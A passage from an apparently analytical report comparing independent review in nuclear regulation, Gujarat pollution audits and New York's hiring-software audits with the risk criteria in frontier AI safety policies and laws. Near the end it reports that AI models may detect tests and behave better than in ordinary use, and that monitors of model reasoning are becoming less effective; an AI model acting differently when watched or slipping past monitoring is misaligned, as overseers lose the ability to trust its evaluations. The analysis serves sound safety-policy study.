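| Multiplied by 0.1% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |

Suppose 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. About 100 of them die of cancer each year, so under the objective the plant may add an average of at most 0.1 deaths a year. A plant that caused one cancer death every ten years would just meet the objective. So would a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that eventually killed 1,000 of these residents. The committee's draft had given extra weight to accidents that killed many people quickly, but the final objectives did not.

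The NRC chose the 0.1% figure by judgment rather than calculation. It considered the figure low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. Many commenters from the industry had wanted 1%.

### What the numbers changed

In 1990 the NRC decided to use the goals to judge its regulations in general, not as licensing requirements, because risk estimates were still too uncertain for licensing decisions. A company still gets its licence by meeting the detailed rules, and reviewers still use engineering judgement.

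The numbers matter more when the NRC considers improvements to existing plants. It uses one severely damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. If a change would reduce the estimated frequency of severe core damage by at least that much, the benefit is clearly substantial, and staff then compare it with the cost. The NRC also uses the benchmark when a company asks to change a plant. Having a benchmark makes it easier to defend spending money on one problem before another.

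Other criteria stayed unsettled. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but did not define a large release. NRC staff gave up on defining it in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the target far stricter than the health objectives. The goals also leave out land contamination, and they leave out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, most of the committee wanted the NRC to explore broader changes to how it treated economic damage, but the NRC chose only to update its guidance.

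Different analysts may also get different results, as the banks did with their identical portfolios. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared plants built to the same design, including Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. The reported chance that certain events would damage the core was 10 to 20 times higher at Callaway. Differences in equipment or operation might explain some of the gap, but the group blamed the risk studies.

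### What the committee's reviews achieved

In the Fermi case, the committee told the people in charge how thin the evidence was when the AEC's chairman was already planning to attend the groundbreaking. It did not uncover a hidden defect. The AEC's licensing chief told the commissioners that everyone working on the application agreed about the known problems and differed only in their optimism. The committee's warning about larger reactors came closer to finding something that insiders had missed. But neither the committee nor the builders foresaw the loose plate, and the reviewers' attention to large pipe breaks prepared them poorly for Three Mile Island.

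The committee clearly changed how the industry behaved. The companies behind the Fermi reactor promised more tests, and manufacturers improved emergency cooling. The committee could also reach an adverse conclusion, as it did in a 1956 letter, but the AEC was free to go ahead anyway, and a numerical limit would not have removed that freedom. Outsiders learned of the letter only because a commissioner read from it. After 1957 they could expect to see the committee's reports.

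This record is evidence against the claim that reviewers without agreed numerical criteria can offer only opinions or political cover. It doesn't prove that the committee made reactors safe enough. The members depended on the AEC for their appointments and much of their information, so they were more independent of the reactor companies than of the AEC, which was promoting the industry.

### Was reactor physics easier?

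A sceptic could reply that the committee managed without numerical goals because its members understood reactors far better than anyone understands AI. They knew the basic laws of a chain reaction, could calculate how much radioactive material a reactor would contain, and could test parts of the design separately. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting from a model's design and training whether it will behave dangerously in a new situation.

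The difference is real, but smaller in the Fermi case than it looks in hindsight. In 1956 the experts could not fully explain why a small reactor of the same type had become unstable. They disagreed about whether further tests would reassure them, and estimates of the probability of a major accident varied by a factor of 10,000 across the wider profession. Better physics also could not have settled how much risk Detroit should accept. Scientists can understand a machine well and still not agree on an acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding that the remaining risk is tolerable.

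The committee members' knowledge helped most in choosing what to ask for. The committee could name experiments that would reduce its doubts, and six years later it could say that the new data had done so. AI reviewers can also ask for more evidence, but they may not know which tests would show how a model will behave outside testing. They also have less time, because an AI developer would probably replace its model several times in the six years that Fermi 1 remained the same project.

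## Factory pollution audits in Gujarat and hiring-software audits in New York

The reactor committee was largely independent of the companies it reviewed, but for decades it had no numerical limit on risk. Factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had numerical limits on pollution to judge against, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to bring in an independent auditor and publish a standard measure of bias. The law sets no pass mark, so its auditors, like the reactor committee, have no limit to judge against. Comparing Gujarat with New York helps to separate the effects of independence from those of criteria, though imperfectly, because New York employers also hire and pay their auditors.

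### Buying a clean report in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and boiler fumes, and sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

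Audit prices suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. In interviews, people at the plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't following up on them, but lost.

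### A randomized trial of better incentives

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random selection, 233 plants came under new rules in 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
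2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
3. Technicians from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

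Late in the second year, the technicians also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors at those plants had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reported reading with the technicians' reading at the same spot.

Under the old rules, auditors mostly reported readings just below the legal limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for airborne particles. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the technicians found 59%.

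The estimates for all pollutants together imply the following shares of readings within the legal limits:

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors being drawn to the better-paid work doesn't explain the result, because the same firms reported differently under the two sets of rules. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets at once. Using data from both years, a comparison within each firm found that reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

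About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. For one measure of organic pollution in wastewater, which had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 203, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

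Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of it. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this, since plants seem to have responded more to the penalties they expected than to the limit itself. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 50% over it.

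### What the bundle cannot separate

All the plants in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment and central payment made the auditors independent of the plants, while the repeat readings and bonuses checked the auditors' own work. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unmonitored auditor could simply keep the money. Some evidence suggests that the bonuses mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, though the timing wasn't randomized.

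The experiment also didn't vary the criteria, because both groups had the same legal limits. Numerical limits alone were not enough to produce honest audits, and auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed and the limits did not. But this doesn't show that the audits could have worked without limits. A plant had reason to fear a truthful report only if the regulator was willing to punish high readings, and to do that the regulator needed some idea of what was too high.

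However, the checks on auditors did not use the limits. The technicians compared one reading with another, and the bonus formula rewarded agreement however much the plant polluted. Such checks require a quantity that two people can measure with similar results, but not a pass mark. New York could have tried checking its auditors this way, because its law also has a standard measurement.

### The impact ratio

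New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. Under the city's guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may use such software only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and they give the required notices. They must also publish a summary of the audit. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

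The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 30% of one group and 45% of another, the first group's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 45 = 0.67. The employer has to publish that ratio, the selection rates behind it, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it first used the software. But it doesn't have to fix the software, stop using it or explain the gap.

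American employment law has a benchmark for this ratio, the four-fifths rule, which the city left out of its law. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has a discriminatory effect. In the example, the software would have to select at least 36% of the first group to reach 0.8. This is only a rule of thumb, since an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio and a higher one doesn't rule out discrimination.

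For software that gives scores, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

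### A formula that auditors applied differently

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. The most-selected group is the denominator of an impact ratio, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For instance, the law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

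In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5% and their ratio would be 0.75. Under this worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

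An auditor can also use test data when an employer has too little real data. One audit used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the software treats people.

Auditors complained about unclear standards. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some thought that auditors should only test the software, while others also advised clients on how to fix it. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer's own company, on the view that this was independent enough. One auditor said that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". One client had no data on its applicants' sex, so it assumed that half were women because half the population is.

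In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur similarly point out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors borrowed existing standards. One firm in the interviews followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, together with draft criteria from another firm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria that practitioners wrote for the New York audits. Practitioners can evidently write criteria while already auditing, as American accountants did in the 1930s. But New York had no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission to collect every report and push auditors towards common practice.

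The auditors were also only partly independent by the definition in the first section. The law bars them from having a financial stake in the employer or the software, but the employer still chooses and pays them, and controls access and publication. Many of the interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. They often needed data from the software's vendor, but the law does not require vendors to cooperate, and some resisted.

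### Most employers published nothing

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might. The students did this in late 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of jobs.

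This doesn't mean that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others could decide that the law didn't cover them. It covers software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision, which the city defined narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can therefore use the same program and have different obligations, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

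The employers that did publish may not have been typical. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that, in their experience, many programs on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer, for unknown reasons, removed a report with two low ratios from its website before the students began searching. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. Because each audit contains many ratios, the two findings conflict less than they appear to, but the later one suggests that bad results sometimes reached the public.

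An employer with a poor audit result has a good financial reason not to publish it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the published audit would give the plaintiffs evidence.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells these bias audits.) DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate checks on employers and problems with how the city handled complaints.

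City staff had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA, a website about the audits. The reviewers were checking whether employers had followed a law and did not have to judge how much bias was acceptable. Even with this fairly simple criterion, the results differed greatly depending on who applied it and how hard they looked.

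The city had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know employers are using. In a summary reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has promised improvements and passed *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study and public report on how such software affects employees.

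### Would a pass mark have fixed New York's law?

A pass mark would not have made the employers that published no audit publish one, because they would still have decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and the city would still rarely have caught those that decided wrongly. It might even have led more employers not to publish, since an employer whose software had a ratio of 0.67 would have had another reason to conclude that a human made the real decision and the law did not apply.

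New York could have left the law without a pass mark but applied it to all software that ranks applicants, and required every employer to file its audit in a public register. Applicants, journalists and federal officials would then have seen every low ratio and could have compared it with the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues consider removing employers' discretion the most important change. They also favour a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, because an employer with a poor result may currently find it safer to hide it than to fix the problem.

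The lack of a pass mark matters more once an audit is published, and it helps explain why a bad result has so little consequence. An auditor who calculates 0.67 has no basis in the law for failing the software, and the employer can keep using it. Employers' discretion and weak enforcement explain why there are so few audits. These causes probably reinforce one another, but no one has tested them separately.

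Gujarat is therefore better evidence than New York. Under its old rules, auditors worked to settled numerical limits but had little independence, and their reports were badly misleading. A dishonest auditor could even use the limits to decide which number to report. This weakens the claim that older industries have good reviewers because they have numerical limits, although such limits may still be necessary. New York doesn't show that independent review fails without a pass mark, because its auditors were only partly independent and most employers never published an audit.

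### How much scrutiny the audits added

| Test | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds what insiders missed | No sign of it | Unclear | Sometimes |
| Changes conduct | Little sign of it | Yes, at the dirtiest plants | At a few employers |
| Can end in an adverse conclusion | Yes, but rarely did | Yes | Not under the law |
| Informs outsiders | Misled the regulator | Informed the regulator | Partly |

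Gujarat's regulator learned new things from the better audits, but the plants' managers may already have known how much they were polluting. Some New York employers do seem to have learned something about their own software. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief. They first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result.

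The evidence that New York's audits changed conduct is mostly anecdotal. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the software for jobs in the city. Dropping it would remove any bias the software introduced, but applicants might be worse off if the human recruiters who replaced it were more biased. Duflo and colleagues could base their conclusion on measured pollution, but nobody has comparable measurements of discrimination across New York's employers.

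New York's law does not provide for an adverse conclusion, but some auditors issued verdicts of their own. Gerchick and colleagues found one that declared whether software had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. This is close to procedural cover, and a pass mark alone would not prevent it, because the missing data could still hide a low ratio.

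New York made audit results more public than Gujarat did, since Gujarat's auditors reported only to the plant and the regulator. Researchers could reanalyse the New York audits and show their flaws, but Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports. The students often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages of an employer's website, and a job applicant would probably have given up sooner.

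## What risk criteria exist for frontier AI

New York's hiring law provides a standard measurement but no pass mark. The rules for frontier AI usually provide neither. Company policies and laws describe catastrophic outcomes, and some contain numbers, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. So the argument's third premise, that AI safety has no agreed quantitative standards, is mostly right. Setting such standards would require a political decision about how much risk to tolerate and a reliable way to measure that risk, which is harder to achieve.

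### What a numerical criterion needs

A complete numerical criterion for risk has four parts:

- an outcome, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people
- the highest probability of that outcome that people will tolerate
- the period, or amount of use, that the probability covers
- a method of measurement that gives different reviewers similar results

The aviation rule limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. Fault trees are used to estimate that probability, though reviewers can disagree about what goes into them.

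For a hypothetical AI version, suppose a regulator decides that a developer's models may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance that someone kills more than 50 people with a biological weapon. A reviewer could multiply the number of groups that try each year by the increase in each group's chance of success. If ten groups try, and each would have a 1 in 100,000 chance without AI, the models may raise that chance to 2 in 100,000:

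10 × (0.00002 − 0.00001) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Nobody knows these inputs well. If a hundred groups try, the same models exceed the limit tenfold. Reviewers can't observe enough real attacks to measure the success rate, so they might run a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory steps with and without the model. They would then have to guess how far the results apply to a real attack. Waiting wouldn't solve this, because by the rule of three, reviewers would need 30,000 years without an attack to support a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year.

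The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them together. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic and 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks. If all twelve used their full allowance, together they would add a risk of about 1 in 830 a year. British aviation regulators faced a similar problem and divided their total permitted risk among 100 failure conditions, but nobody has divided a total limit on AI risk among companies.

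### Why Anthropic stopped fixing safeguards in advance

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The policy used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and tied each to required safeguards. It did not put a number on "acceptable".

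The first version did contain some numbers about testing, including a sixfold buffer meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous. The company dropped the figure in October 2024. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

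It also became harder to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. One threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which kept capability thresholds but dropped the fixed lists of safeguards for future levels, which the company had come to see as "overly rigid". Anthropic could not specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It recommended instead that a developer who reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic admitted that people may differ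 widely on what counts as good risk assessment, and the accountants' rule on suitable criteria is meant to prevent this kind of inconsistency.

Anthropic also cited competition, arguing that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. It therefore turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

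Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. New York employers had a similar reason not to publish a low impact ratio. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy because it dropped the commitment to pause. They later became more positive, partly because they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

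### Three revisions in five months

Anthropic revised its new thresholds three times between February and July 2026. Two of the revisions concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April, Anthropic said it meant the first, which is probably much harder to reach because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

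Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a developer that doubled the pace would achieve that gain in one year.

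The July revision also addressed an ambiguity about what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic now requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools only bring it back to the old rate, that does not count. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. Alternatively, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

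Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The multiple of two is clear enough, but nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

The third revision, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The February threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make weapons with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic narrowed the kind of help that counts, so the AI must now "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. This means a well-funded team must be able to use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic also widened the range of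 weapons to include those with the potential to do about as much damage as COVID-19.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, applied the revised thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that, according to the report, the company's models may give significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new weapons threshold. They might have met the old threshold, but it also required a deadlier weapon, so we can't be sure.

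The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather companies honoured their thresholds even then, and made some real sacrifices to do so, because a commitment is meant to bind a company that is in a hurry. But he expects them to act on obvious dangers their thresholds don't cover, and he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had recently made good decisions about what to release.

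Anthropic has since held models back even though no numerical limit required it to. On November 30 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Anthropic can change its thresholds without outside approval, so they are not settled criteria. Its board approves each change after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but both are part of Anthropic's governance. Unlike JPMorgan, which did not tell investors it had changed its VaR model, Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of the changes, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold changes.

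### Risk in words

Anthropic's history of the policy describes its risk reports as quantifying risk. The August report does break the risk from misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developers did not intend and would object to, into factors that anyone could multiply:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

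But the report states its main claims about these factors in words rather than numbers. It rates one serious form of misalignment as "very unlikely", and the resulting harm as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail, for a combined risk of 0.2%. Another might take them to mean 5% and 40%, for a combined risk of 2%. Both readers could agree with the whole report and still differ tenfold in their estimates of the risk.

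A phrase like "very unlikely" is harder for a reviewer to prove wrong than a number, because it is compatible with a wide range of outcomes. Two battery failures were enough to refute Boeing's predicted rate for the 787. Still, the phrase may honestly reflect how little the company knows, and a made-up number would not be an improvement.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a comparable level, at which AI progresses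 substantially faster than in the past, but it does not specify how much faster.

The three companies have much the same concern, but one sets its threshold at progress twice as fast as before, another at five times as fast, and the third at "substantially" faster. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's lower level calls for safeguards earlier. Even so, a reviewer who judged each company only by its own policy might pass one developer and fail another for the same rate of progress.

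### What the laws define

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, each signatory writes its own criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must define measurable risk levels, based mainly on what its models can do. It must also justify these levels and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the developer must reduce it before proceeding.

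The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who look for qualified evaluators and find none. This adds some independence without settling the risk criteria. A developer could choose lenient risk levels, but it has to explain them to the EU's AI Office, which can object.

Frontier AI laws in California and Illinois broadly define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's law covers only certain causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability. Large developers choose their own thresholds for judging whether a model could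 pose such a risk, and must publish them.

The field has not even agreed on how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. An AI-assisted cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property could count as catastrophic under California's definition and still fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and covers the state definitions in separate documents. A finding that a company's catastrophic risk is low therefore means little until the reader knows which definition the reviewer used.

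| Rule | Outcome | Highest tolerable probability | Period | Who decides how to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical limit | More than 50 deaths from a biological weapon | 1 in 10,000 | One year | Regulator |
| Anthropic | Described abilities, such as doubling the pace of AI progress | None | One year, for the pace only | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Several months, for self-improvement only | OpenAI |
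| EU code | Types of large-scale risk, such as loss of control | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer, often with outside evaluators |
| California and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None | None | Mostly the developer |

### Proposals for a number

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI recommended that companies define limits directly in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, and use them to help choose capability thresholds. They said companies should still base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable. They thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to choose the limits.

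The NRC made a similar compromise on reactors when it adopted numerical goals but would not use them to license individual plants. It chose its 0.1% figure by judgement. A legislature could choose a tolerable probability for AI by judgement too, without waiting for better science.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a highly advanced system. He compared this to how physicists calculated, before the first nuclear test, whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists could work from known nuclear reactions, while an estimate for AI depends heavily on assumptions about systems that no one has built yet.

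These proposals have had little effect on the rules so far. The EU code, the two state laws and Anthropic's current policy all lack a maximum probability. The newest suggestions concern pace instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. To enforce such a limit, regulators would need to measure the pace of progress, so they would face some of the problems that made Anthropic revise its own threshold.

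### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Aircraft parts don't present this difficulty, because a component such as a battery cell fails in the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models may be aware they are being tested more often than the company believes. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and more so if a model is dangerously misaligned.

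If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, the rule of three suggests that it misbehaves at most 0.3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 900 of them, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit rises to 3 ÷ 100 = 3%. The problem may be smaller in practice, since a model that suspects a test may still act as it normally would, or larger, since a model could recognise a test without showing it.

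Developers can also watch a model while it works, typically by having another AI model review its actions and written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that this is getting harder. Its tests indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

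Ordinary tests of ability can also become too easy. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements because its models have reached the top of the scale. Developers can write harder tests, but they can't easily compare the new results with old ones, and a numerical limit based on the old test becomes useless.

### Is it too early to audit?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks much of the talk about auditing and verification is premature. She gives two main reasons in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). First, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to cleanly confirm or refute. Second, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies may simply have taught their models to do well on the existing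 tests.

She wants outsiders to work more like scientists. They would come up with hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence inside the companies, and publish as much of it as they can. She expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share this privately.
- Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast progress, could take part in writing standards.
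- Readers could judge the evaluators, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Cotra accepts that AI lacks agreed standards, but she still sees a use for outside review because independent investigators can help produce the evidence for setting them. She considers verification and auditing valuable roles for later, and she ultimately wants uniform standards that apply to every company, including internationally.

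One reply, which fits the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, is that auditors can already check narrower claims. Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. This review has usable criteria, such as whether Anthropic published a report on time, but by design it doesn't cover whether the outcome was safe.

American accounting partly supports both sides. Auditors started work long before their standards were settled, but the pressure for common rules would probably have been weaker if companies had not had to file their accounts publicly.

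The most practical objection is secrecy. Anthropic lists trade secrets, legal duties, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for removing material from its risk reports. Some of these reasons are good. For example, a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could be useful to an attacker. Cotra concedes that full transparency is impossible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

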